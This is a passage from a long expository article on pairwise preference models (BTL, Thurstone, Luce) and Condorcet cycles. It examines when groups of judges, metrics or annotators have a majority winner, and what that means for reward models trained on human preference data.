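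These are different stories about what happens in a judge's head, but their predictions for pairs are hard to tell apart:

| Model | p(a,c) when p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Dawkins's threshold model | 0.82 |
| BTL | 0.84 |
| Thurstone's Case V | 0.85 |

Yellott reports that all three fit Dawkins's extensive pairwise data very well, so a good fit for one of them is weak evidence for its particular curve.

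The equal variances in Case V matter for strong transitivity. If the impressions are independent and normal but have unequal variances, the option with the highest average still beats every other. But it may beat a weak option less reliably than an option with a less variable impression does, because its impression varies more.

If the distributions can have different shapes, there may not even be a winner. For example, suppose three three-sided dice have the numbers 2, 4, 9 on the first, 1, 6, 8 on the second and 3, 5, 7 on the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three dice produce numbers on the same scale and have an average of 5, but no single score per die can explain these results. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model guarantees a winner because it assumes that one fixed score per option determines every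 pairwise probability.

### Games that are transitive but not additive

Competitive games can test the model because some pairs of players meet often enough for us to estimate the probability that one beats the other. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that many real games are roughly transitive but don't have additive log-odds. In their simplest example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 slightly more than half the time, so player 1 is the Condorcet winner, while player 2 beats player 3 almost always. If these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, additivity would require player 1 to beat player 3 with probability 0.96 instead of 0.55. An Elo rating fitted to the complete table of probabilities ranks player 2 first.

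Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When every v is positive, the log-odds of player i over player j are

v(i) v(j) (u(i) − u(j))

A player with a high v beats weaker players more reliably and also loses to stronger ones more reliably. If every v is 1, the model is the ordinary Elo rating. In the general form, the log-odds that i beats j are x(i)v(j) − v(i)x(j), where v can also be negative. When v is positive, the strength u is x/v. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, the resulting table is either fully transitive or has a cycle running through all the players. Unlike Elo, this model can therefore be transitive or cyclic when fitted to data.

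They used more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and more than 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, every fitted v was positive, so the fitted model was transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. In a separate test on a collection of other games, they hid 20% of the pairwise results and predicted them from the rest. The model with two numbers generally did better than Elo, especially in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker. Because the hidden results weren't used to fit the model, the improvement isn't just due to having more numbers to adjust.

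The chess result is limited evidence for a Condorcet winner. Any table without 0s and 1s is a sum of several such two-number patterns, at most one of which is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest pattern is transitive, but the smaller patterns can still reverse a close result and create a cycle. The filter also leaves out most pairs of players.

### Debreu's objection

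The economist Gérard Debreu raised the most famous objection to the choice axiom in 1960. His example involved a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, but later writers usually use buses. Gul and colleagues describe a traveller who can take a yellow bus, a red bus or a train, and who is equally likely to choose either option in any pair. The axiom implies that all three options have equal strength, so the traveller should take each a third of the time when all three are available. But someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus may well take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

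Whatever makes the traveller want a bus today applies to both colours, so the random errors for the two buses are not independent. Yellott's drinks example avoids this problem only because every drink has the same number of copies.

The pairwise model can still fit this example, since three equal strengths reproduce all three pairs. A small change creates a problem for pairwise data too. Suppose the red bus is a minute faster, so that 95% of travellers prefer it to the yellow one, while the yellow bus and the train still tie. The BTL model then requires 95% to prefer the red bus to the train. A minute is unlikely to persuade that many people, and the real figure may be 51%. The red bus is the Condorcet winner either way, but the model greatly exaggerates its lead over the train. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce several versions of the same answer with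 small differences in wording, so similar cases are not unusual.

Experiments have found systematic violations of the axiom. In 1977 Luce discussed a number of them but defended the axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for consistent choice that remains useful even where people depart from it. The bus example is awkward for this defence, because a traveller who ignores the buses' colour is not being irrational.

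Gul and colleagues explain more precisely when the axiom should hold. In their model, the judge first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", using Luce's formula, and then picks an option that has it. If no two options share an attribute, this reduces to Luce's original rule. In the simplest version, where an option either has an attribute or lacks it, an option beats another exactly when its attributes have a higher total value. Near-duplicates then distort the BTL probabilities, but there is still a Condorcet winner, ties aside. In the full version, where options can have an attribute to different degrees, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed, because the model can approximate any population of consistent judges, including the three whose votes form a cycle.

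### Transitivity is an assumption of the model

Suppose that 70% of judges prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, and that nobody has compared a with c. A BTL model fits these results perfectly and predicts that 84% of judges prefer a to c. The true figure could be 40%, in which case the three options form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, and the fit would not reveal this.

Collecting the missing comparison would expose the problem in the votes, but fitting a BTL model to all three pairs would still produce a winner or a tie for first place. Because the model assumes transitivity, testing for it requires the pairwise votes themselves or a model that allows cycles.

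## How can consistent judges produce a cycle together?

Consistent judges can form a cycle because a different majority decides each pair. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. The 23 voters who belong to both of the first two majorities rank the options A, B, C, so they prefer A to C. Only 2 of the other 37 voters also prefer A to C, so C beats A by 35 votes to 25.

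*Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that, except in the simplest cases, a group is likely to contain several different majorities. This is easy to miss when we say that "the majority prefers A to B and B to C", as if the same people held both preferences. If they did, they would also prefer A to C, and there would be enough of them to win that vote too.

### The six rankings

Three options have six possible rankings, which form three pairs of opposites. A judge who ranks the options a, b, c (abc for short) and one who ranks them c, b, a disagree about every pair, so their votes cancel out. Only the surplus within each pair of opposites affects the result:

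- x = share of judges with abc − share with cba
- y = share of judges with bca − share with acb
- z = share of judges with cab − share with bac

Judges with abc or cab prefer a to b, while those with bca prefer b to a, so a's lead over b, p(a,b) − p(b,a), is x + z − y. Similarly, b leads c by x + y − z, and c leads a by y + z − x. The options form a cycle in this direction if all three leads are positive, which means that each of x, y and z must be smaller than the sum of the other two.

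Three lengths can form a triangle under exactly the same condition. The condition also forces x, y and z to be positive, because any two of the leads add up to twice x, y or z. For a cycle in the opposite direction, −x, −y and −z must meet the condition instead. Elsholtz and List (2005) prove an equivalent version in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* and credit it to Miller.

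Condorcet's 60 voters meet the condition:

| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 23 | CBA | 8 | 15 |
| BCA | 17 | ACB | 0 | 17 |
| CAB | 10 | BAC | 2 | 8 |

The largest surplus, 17, is less than 15 + 8. If seven more voters with the ranking BAC joined the group, the surplus of 8 would fall to 1, and 17 would be more than 15 + 1. The cycle would then disappear, and B would be the Condorcet winner.

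A group can therefore avoid a cycle in two ways. One of the three surpluses may have the opposite sign from the others, or one may be at least as large as the other two combined. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, call these surpluses net preferences. They stress that a group can contain all six rankings and still have no cycle, as long as opposing votes cancel enough of the votes that would produce one.

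### Every majority relation is possible

With more options, we can pick any winner for each pair, and some group of consistent judges will have exactly those majorities. McGarvey proved this in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953).

The proof adds two judges for each pair. If a is supposed to beat b, the first judge ranks a first, b second and the other options below them in any order. The second judge ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. Both judges prefer a to b, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Once every pair has its two judges, each intended winner leads by two votes. To make a pair tie, we leave out its two judges.

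For a cycle of three options, this method gives six judges, two for each ranking in the three-judge example. For ten options it gives 90 judges, and every majority is 46 to 44. The theorem covers only which option wins each pair, and the triangle inequality still limits the margins, so consistent judges can't form a cycle of three with majorities of 90%. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends the theorem from simple majority to a wider class of voting rules, as long as no individual voter has too much power.

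*Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns with showing that n + 2 judges are enough for n options, down from n(n − 1), so ten options need at most 12 judges. Erdős and Moser, together with Stearns, showed that for very long lists the number of judges needed grows only in proportion to n/log n.

*Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three judges can produce every pattern of majorities on up to seven options, which already allow more than two million patterns. Five judges can produce every pattern on up to 12 options, but Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found patterns on 22 options that five judges can't produce. Despite these limits, three judges can form a cycle on a list of any length.

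### Two groups that each follow the BTL model

A population can have a cycle even if it consists of two groups that each follow a BTL model exactly. Suppose group 1 is 60% of the population and gives a, b and c rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Group 2 is the other 40% and gives them rewards of 10, 5 and 0.

| | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(a,b) | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.559 |
| p(b,c) | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.559 |
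| p(a,c) | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.472 |

Group 1's Condorcet winner is c and group 2's is a. In the whole population, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

The cycle comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep for small reward gaps and nearly flat for large ones. In group 2, 99.3% of members prefer a to b at a gap of 5, so doubling the gap for a against c can add at most 0.7 percentage points. In group 1, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 cuts support for a from 27% to 12%. Support for a in the whole population therefore gains 0.3 points from group 2 and loses 9 points from group 1, falling from 56% against b to 47% against c.

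The individual judges can all be consistent. As in the previous section, each person may have a fixed ranking that deviates from the group's rewards by Gumbel-distributed amounts. The population then contains these rankings:

| Ranking | Share | Opposite ranking | Share | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 41% | cba | 29% | 12% |
| bca | 13% | acb | 4% | 9% |
| cab | 11% | bac | 2% | 9% |

There is a cycle because 12 is less than 9 + 9. The cycle depends on the members of group 1 having different rankings. If they all ranked the options c, b, a and everyone in group 2 ranked them a, b, c, then c would beat both a and b by 60% to 40%.

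Whether a cycle appears also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With these rewards, the population's preferences form a cycle only if group 1 makes up between about 57% and 68% of it. Below that range, a is the Condorcet winner, and above it, c is.

Two groups of equal size can never produce a cycle. Let r₁ and r₂ be their rewards, and let σ be the logistic curve, so that

p(a,b) = ½σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + ½σ(r₂(a) − r₂(b))

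Option a beats b if the two σ terms add up to more than 1. Because the curve is symmetrical, 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), so this happens exactly when

σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) > σ(r₂(b) − r₂(a))

The curve always rises, so this is equivalent to r₁(a) − r₁(b) > r₂(b) − r₂(a), which rearranges to r₁(a) + r₂(a) > r₁(b) + r₂(b). The option with the higher total reward therefore wins each contest, and because each option has a single total, the results can't form a cycle. The proof works for any number of options and also for Thurstone's normal curve.

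Any unequal split between the two groups allows a cycle for some choice of rewards. Suppose the larger group has share w and nearly everyone in the smaller group prefers a to b, b to c and a to c. The smaller group's preferred option then wins a contest if its support in the larger group is above about 1 − 1/(2w), which is 0.167 when w is 0.6. If the larger group ranks the options in the opposite order, there is always a reward gap that puts this support above the threshold, while twice the gap puts it below. Using that gap between a and b and between b and c makes a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. In the example, the two levels of support are 0.269 and 0.119.

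Even without a cycle, the combined population usually doesn't follow a BTL model. If the two groups in the example were equal in size, p(a,b) and p(b,c) would both be 0.63, and BTL would require p(a,c) to be 0.75. It would actually be 0.56, although a would still be the Condorcet winner. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that some mixtures of BTL models fit no single BTL model. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) cites this, along with cycles, as a reason to train language models without assuming a BTL reward.

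Majority preference and average reward also disagree in this example. The population's average rewards are 4 for a, 2.6 for b and 1.2 for c, yet c beats a. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that a majority and an average reward gap can differ in sign because the curve isn't straight. To rank options by average reward, we need repeated answers from the same person about the same pair, because asking more people one question each only measures the majority more precisely. Such repeated answers are scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three per user.

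But it isn't obvious that the average reward should count for more than the majority. Group 2's large rewards may mean that its members care more about the outcome, or only that they agree with one another more closely. Pairwise choices can't distinguish the two.

### Disagreements that can't form a cycle

Some patterns of preferences rule out cycles, however many judges hold each view. The best known is *single-peakedness*, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that every judge has a favourite and likes the others less as we move away from it in either direction.

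Suppose five people live along a straight street and are choosing a site for a bus stop, and each wants it as close to home as possible. The site outside the middle person's house is the Condorcet winner. The middle person and the two on the right prefer it to any site further left, and the middle person and the two on the left prefer it to any site further right. With an odd number of judges, Black's result guarantees a full majority ranking as well as a winner.

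Amartya Sen found a more general condition in 1966, called *value restriction*. Every set of three options must include one that no judge ranks first among the three, or one that no judge ranks second, or one that no judge ranks last. The option and the position can differ from set to set.

Elsholtz and List's proof uses the six possible rankings of a, b and c. A cycle in one direction requires judges with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and a cycle in the other direction requires cba, acb and bac. In each set, every option appears once in first place, once in second and once in last. If no judge puts b last, for example, then cab is missing from the first set and acb from the second, so neither cycle can occur. When there are no ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so ruling out cycles of three rules out all cycles.

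Each of the three positions matches a familiar kind of disagreement. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle option last. If residents of a street are choosing a site there for a rubbish tip and each wants it as far from home as possible, nobody ranks the middle site first. If everyone either loves or hates one option, nobody ranks it second.

Value restriction depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many judges hold them. No weaker condition of this kind can rule out cycles, because it would have to allow all three rankings from one of the sets above, and three judges who each hold a different one of those rankings produce a cycle together.

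Both conditions are demanding when applied strictly. If the options are arranged along a line in a fixed order, 4 of the 6 possible rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 16 of the 120 rankings of five options are, and about 1% of the rankings of seven. A single exception can also create a cycle. In an example from Feld and Grofman, 50 of 101 judges rank the options a, b, c, another 50 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. The first 100 rankings are single-peaked with b in the middle of the line. With the last judge included, a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50.

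That cycle depends on two contests decided by one vote, and judges who aren't single-peaked usually do less damage. If their rankings are more or less random, their votes largely cancel and the single-peaked judges decide the result. Feld and Grofman conclude that a large electorate needs only slightly more shared structure than chance would give it to avoid a cycle, although they admit that several groups, each ordering the options along a different line, might still produce one. Survey data support the view that Sen's condition, value restriction, is stricter than necessary. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, examined four US National Election Study datasets and found that all four violated the condition but had transitive majorities.

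### When options differ in two dimensions

Single-peakedness depends on all the judges placing the options along the same line. Suppose three people in open country are choosing a site for a well, and each again wants it as close to home as possible. The second person lives 10 km north of the first, and the third lives 10 km east of the first. Site a is 3 km east of the first home, site b is 7 km north of it, and site c is 7 km east and 3 km north of it.

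| | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3.0 km | 7.0 km | 7.6 km | a, b, c |
| Person 2 | 10.4 km | 3.0 km | 9.9 km | b, c, a |
| Person 3 | 7.0 km | 12.2 km | 4.2 km | c, a, b |

These are the rankings of the three-judge example, so the sites form a cycle. (One person who weighs several attributes can end up in a similar circle.)

No other site would be a Condorcet winner either. Each pair of homes defines a straight line, and no point lies on all three lines. Every site is therefore off at least one line, and moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both homes on the line, so two of the three people would agree to move it.

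Voting on one dimension at a time can choose a site even when a majority prefers another. The first home has the same east–west position as one of the other two homes and the same north–south position as the remaining one, so separate votes on the two coordinates would put the well at the first person's home. But the other two people would both prefer a site 5 km east and 5 km north of it, which is 7.1 km from each of their homes instead of 10.

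The American economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of people, a site that beats all others essentially requires one home in the middle and the rest in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A small move by one person can destroy this balance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that when there is no winner, virtually all points generally belong to the same cycle. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any site to almost any other, including from a reasonable compromise to a site that everyone likes less.

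These results apply when every point on the map is an option. A short list of options may still have a Condorcet winner. If the three people can choose only among the first person's door, site a and site b, the door is the Condorcet winner. Persons 1 and 2 prefer it to site a, and persons 1 and 3 prefer it to site b. Person 2's home is 10 km from the door and 10.4 km from site a.

### Criteria in the place of voters

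The judges in these results don't have to be people. Any set of criteria that each rank the same options can form a cycle in the same way. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the metrics of a benchmark as voters and language models as the options. They use MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with results for 23 models from an evaluation framework called HELM. On the subject of formal logic, three metrics rank three older models as follows:

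| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but their search method makes this number high. They tried all 20 sets of three metrics from a list of six and looked for a cycle among any three models. With 22 models there are 1,540 sets of three, so a subject could have roughly 30,000 chances to produce a cycle.

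Cycles were much less common when they fixed the metrics and the models in advance. Using accuracy, time and length on 83 selected sets of three or more models, they found a full majority ranking in 81% of cases and a Condorcet winner in 84%. The choice of metrics made a large difference:

| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majorities |
|---|---|---|
| All measure accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
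| Two measure accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One measures accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

When two of the three metrics measure nearly the same thing, they usually agree and so form the majority on every pair. A cycle requires three metrics that rank the options differently. Even then, many cases that don't meet the sufficient conditions have a winner. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and test time on 80 datasets from OpenML, another collection of benchmarks. Only 4 of the datasets met one of their conditions for transitivity, but 61 had a Condorcet winner.

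A cycle among metrics is also easier to resolve than one among people, because fairness doesn't require giving metrics equal votes. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because its answers are 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, although it answers 25 percentage points fewer questions correctly. Someone who cares more about accuracy can count it twice. GPT-4 then beats Qwen1.5 by three votes to one and ties with GPT-3.5, so no model beats it.

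## How does the chance of a winner depend on the number of judges and options?

McGarvey's theorem shows that consistent judges can produce any pattern of majorities, but not how often they will. To calculate this, we need an assumption about which rankings the judges are likely to hold. The simplest is *impartial culture*, in which each judge independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Most of the theory starts from this assumption, although it is unrealistic because it means that the population as a whole favours no option over any other.

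### Three options

Three judges with six possible rankings each can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle needs one judge with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, or one with each of the reverse rankings. There are 6 ways to assign each set of three rankings to the judges, so 12 of the 216 combinations (1 in 18, or 5.6%) form a cycle.

The figure rises to 6.9% for five judges and levels off at 8.8% for very large groups. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, review the calculation behind that limit. Option a is the Condorcet winner if it leads both b and c. Under impartial culture each lead is equally likely to go either way, so if the two leads were independent, a would have both with probability 1/4, and one of the three options would win with probability 3/4. But the leads are not independent. A ranking puts a above both rivals or below both in four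 cases out of six, and between them in the other two, which gives a correlation of 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. In a large group the leads follow a normal distribution, and two normal quantities with that correlation are both positive with probability

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304

Three options have three such chances, so there is a winner with probability 0.912.

When every pair of options is tied in the population, adding judges doesn't bring the chance of a winner closer to 1, because there is no underlying majority for a larger sample to reflect. The result depends on random imbalances in the sample, at any sample size.

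For three options, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six rankings at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and found a cycle in roughly 6% of cases. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) gives the exact value for very large groups as 1/16. Most populations drawn this way have clear majorities, and 1/16 is the proportion that have a cycle.

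### Adding options

Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture from half a century of calculations. Some of the values are:

| Judges | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.840 | 0.761 | 0.729 |
| 7 | 0.925 | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| Very many | 0.912 | 0.749 | 0.631 | 0.585 |

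Adding options affects the chance of a winner much more than adding judges does. The chance is higher than the share of possible majority relations that have a winner. With five options, only 320 of the 1,024 possible relations (31%) have one, but random rankings produce a winner at least 75% of the time. The more cyclic relations are less likely because each judge's ranking is transitive.

In 1968 Mark Garman and Morton Kamien calculated the chance of a winner for small groups and conjectured that, for any fixed number of judges, it falls to zero as the number of options grows. May (1971) proved this in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting*. With three judges and n options, the chance is close to 2.78/√n when n is large. For more than three judges, May showed only that the chance falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and the true rate remained unknown for the next fifty years.

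Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found that with 2k − 1 judges and n options, the chance of a winner is close to a constant times n^(−(k−1)/k), where the constant depends only on k. For three judges, k = 2, so the chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n, which matches May's result. The formula gives three judges a 28% chance of a winner with 100 options, slightly above the true figure, and a 2.8% chance with 10,000.

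### Rankings from a Luce model

Impartial culture treats all options as equally good, so these results might not hold when some options are better than others. Liu and colleagues tested this with a ranking version of Luce's model. A judge picks a first choice by Luce's formula, removes it, picks a second choice from the remaining options in the same way, and continues until every option is ranked. With strengths 4, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, the ranking abc has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. If all the strengths are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture.

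We get the same rankings from the race between random events in the section on the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Each option has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, and the judge ranks the options in the order their clocks ring. The population's pairwise probabilities therefore follow the BTL model exactly. Because the clocks are independent, a judge's ranking of one set of options is independent of the same judge's ranking of any set that shares no options with it.

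That independence gives a short proof that cycles become almost certain on long lists. We can divide the options into blocks of three. Under impartial culture with three judges, each block is free of cycles with probability 17/18, and the blocks are independent, so the chance that no block contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), with n/3 rounded down. For 100 options this is 15%, and for 300 it is 0.3%. The real chance of avoiding a cycle is much lower, because the argument uses only 33 of the 161,700 sets of three among 100 options. (For panels of four, Liu and colleagues use blocks of four, since four judges with strict rankings can't form a cycle of three.)

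Liu and colleagues extend the proof to unequal strengths, provided they all lie between two fixed positive bounds. The chance of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added, but the rate they guarantee can be extremely slow. If the strongest option is ten times as strong as the weakest, the proof guarantees each block of three only a 1 in 216 million chance of a cycle in a given direction. The actual rate is much faster, because on a long list we can put options of nearly equal strength in the same block, and each such block has nearly the same 1 in 18 chance as before.

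A cycle somewhere on the list doesn't rule out a winner, so the winner needs a separate theorem. With m judges and strengths between fixed bounds, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to powers of log n, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is Sauermann's rate in different notation, now with unequal strengths and with even panels included.

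| Judges | Exponent | With 100 times as many options, the chance falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 10 |
| 5 | −2/3 | 22 |
| 7 | −3/4 | 32 |
| Large odd number | close to −1 | 100 |
| Any even number from 4 up | −1 | 100 |

Even panels have the steepest rate because a tie is enough to stop an option from winning.

### Where the exponent comes from

An option x is not the winner if some rival ranks above it on at least ⌈m/2⌉ of the m judges' lists. With three judges, two lists are enough. Suppose there are 10,000 options of equal strength and x is in the top 100 (the top 1%) on every list. A given rival is then above x on any one list with probability at most 1%, and on two or more lists with probability at most about 3 in 10,000. Averaged over x's possible positions in the top 100, the expected number of such rivals is less than one, so x has a good chance of winning.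 Each option has a one in a million chance of being in the top 1% of all three lists. With 10,000 options, this suggests that the chance of a winner is about 1%, which is the same order of magnitude as the true figure of 2.8%.

The general case works the same way. Let l = ⌈m/2⌉, and suppose option x is in the top fraction f of every list. A given rival is above x on l lists with probability roughly f^l, so x is likely to beat all n rivals only if f is at most about n^(−1/l). The chance that x is that high on all m lists is f^m = n^(−m/l), and multiplying by the n options gives roughly n^(1 − m/l) for the chance of a winner. As long as the bounds A and B hold, unequal strengths change these probabilities by at most a constant factor, so the exponent stays the same.

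This shows that the chance is at least that large. The harder half of the proof must rule out less even ways to win, such as ranking first on one list and in the middle on the others. Liu and colleagues take the l lists on which x does worst, count the rivals above x on each, and multiply the counts. If the product is much larger than n^(l−1), some rival almost certainly ranks above x on all l lists, which prevents x from winning. With three judges, for example, x can realistically win only if the product of the two larger counts is at most about n. In general, the chance that the product is small enough is again n^(−m/l), up to logarithmic factors.

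The theorem describes the limit as the number of options grows, and gives little information about any particular list. For three judges and equal strengths, the explicit upper bound on the chance of a winner is above 1, and so uninformative, until the list has more than 10³⁰ options. Evidence for lists of realistic length comes from Sauermann's formula, which has an exact constant, and from simulations. Liu and colleagues simulated panels of three to six judges with 100 to 400 options, where one option was up to 1.65 times as strong as the rest, and the results followed the predicted rate.

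### The order of the limits

Under the Luce model, the population follows the BTL model exactly, so the strongest option beats every other and there are no cycles. But a panel of judges drawn from that population almost certainly has a cycle and no winner if the list of options is long enough.

Both statements are true because one concerns a majority of the population and the other a majority of a small panel. Suppose one response has strength 10 and has 10,000 rivals of strength 1. In the population, 91% of judges prefer it to any given rival. In a panel of three, each judge ranks about 900 rivals above this favourite on average, and two random sets of 900 out of 10,000 share about 80 members. Any rival that two judges rank above the favourite beats it by at least two votes to one. The favourite therefore wins only if no two judges rank the same rival above it, which happens in about 0.2%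 of panels. Another response wins in about 3% of panels, and the rest have no winner.

With 21 judges from the same population, a rival must rank above the favourite on at least 11 lists to beat it. A given rival has about a 1 in 2 million chance of doing this, so the chance that any of the 10,000 does is at most about 0.5%. The favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner in more than 99% of such panels. If there were enough rivals, at least one would probably still beat the favourite.

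The limiting chance of a winner depends on whether the number of judges or the number of options grows first. If the options are fixed and one is stronger than all the others, the chance tends to 1 as judges are added. If the panel is fixed and the strengths are bounded, the chance tends to 0 as options are added. In the special case of impartial culture, the order makes no difference. With unlimited judges, the chance is only 51% for ten options, and Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that it falls steadily to 0 as options are added.

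Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of judges and options grow together, but a bound gives part of the answer. If a share p of the population, above one half, prefers the favourite to a given rival, the chance that the rival at least ties with it on a panel of m judges is at most (2√(p(1−p)))^m. This bound shrinks by a constant factor with each extra judge, so the number of judges needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Ten times as many rivals require about four more judges at p = 0.91 and about 113 more at p = 0.6.

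That calculation assumes that the favourite keeps its lead as the list grows. If the new options are nearly as strong as the favourite, the lead shrinks and the panel has to grow much faster. With 101 options whose strengths are spaced evenly from 1 to 2, a judge prefers the best to the second best with probability 0.501. It takes about 160,000 judges just for the expected lead to equal one standard deviation of the sampling error. Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of judges needed.

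Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that reward models are fundamentally unable to fully capture human preferences. In the Luce model, this is true of a fixed panel whose majorities contain a cycle, but not of the population the panel came from, because the logarithms of the strengths are a reward that captures the population's preferences exactly. The panel's cycle is real if only its members' preferences count, but it is sampling error if developers want to know what a wider public prefers. In that case, a model that ignored the cycle would be more accurate than one that reproduced it.

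### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Many theorists have regarded impartial culture as the assumption about a population that makes cycles most likely, and Tsetlin and colleagues prove a version of this for three options. If a population's majority preferences, counting ties, are transitive, the probability that a very large sample from it contains a cycle is at most 8.8%, the figure for impartial culture, and is zero unless all three pairs are tied in the population. Allowing judges to be indifferent between options also lowers the probability, to 5.6% in one simulation they cite. Almost any other change lowers it too, so they warn against treating the drop as evidence that the new assumption is realistic.

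List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, calls impartial culture "a rather unstable limiting case". If one of the six rankings is slightly more common than 1/6 and another that is not its opposite is slightly less common, the chance of a cycle may fall to zero as judges are added. The chance can also rise to one if the deviations follow the pattern of Condorcet's cycle. List thinks deviations that reduce the chance to zero are probably more common, because they require less of a coincidence and because observed cycles are rare.

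The result of Tsetlin and colleagues applies to very large samples, and they give a counterexample for smaller ones. Suppose 50.2% of a population ranks the options a, b, c, while 24.9% ranks them c, a, b and 24.9% ranks them b, c, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner, but only 50.2% prefer it to c. In a panel of 101 judges, a almost always beats b and b almost always beats c, but c beats a about 48% of the time, so nearly half of all such panels have a cycle. Hardly any panels of a million judges have one.

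The other condition is that the population isn't cyclic. Without it, the chance of a winner can be far lower than under impartial culture. Sauermann proves that, for any number of options and any odd number of judges, the chance is lowest when the population contains only the rotations of a single ranking (abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc for four options), each equally often. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari also derive the minimum. With three judges, it is 7/9 for three options, compared with 17/18 under impartial culture, and 3% for 100 options, compared with roughly 25%.

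With 100 options, 99% of this population prefers each option to the next one in the rotation, so voters are far from evenly split. Sauermann uses this example to refute William Gehrlein's claim that a winner is least likely when voters are closest to evenly split on every pair.

### What carries over to real feedback

The theorems apply to real preference data only as far as their assumptions hold, and the most obvious mismatch is the number of responses ranked. A language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, annotators typically rank only a few. Even under impartial culture, three judges ranking four responses produce a Condorcet winner 89% of the time. The results for long lists matter more when developers sample hundreds of responses to one prompt and want to pick the best by majority vote. A small panel may then have no winner, but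 that is poor evidence that the wider population has none.

The bounds on the strengths matter just as much, because they require every new option to be at least some fixed fraction as strong as the best. If each option is instead ten times as strong as the next, three judges have a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, however long the list becomes, because almost all the added options are too weak to be ranked above the first by two of the three judges. Responses sampled from one good model may well be close enough in quality to meet this requirement, but nonsense responses added to lengthen the list would not.

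Liu and colleagues relax the assumption that every judge follows the Luce model. A minority of judges may have any rankings, as long as these don't depend on the other judges' rankings. If one judge on a panel of five has such rankings, the chance of a winner still tends to zero, but the guaranteed rate of convergence slows from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/3).

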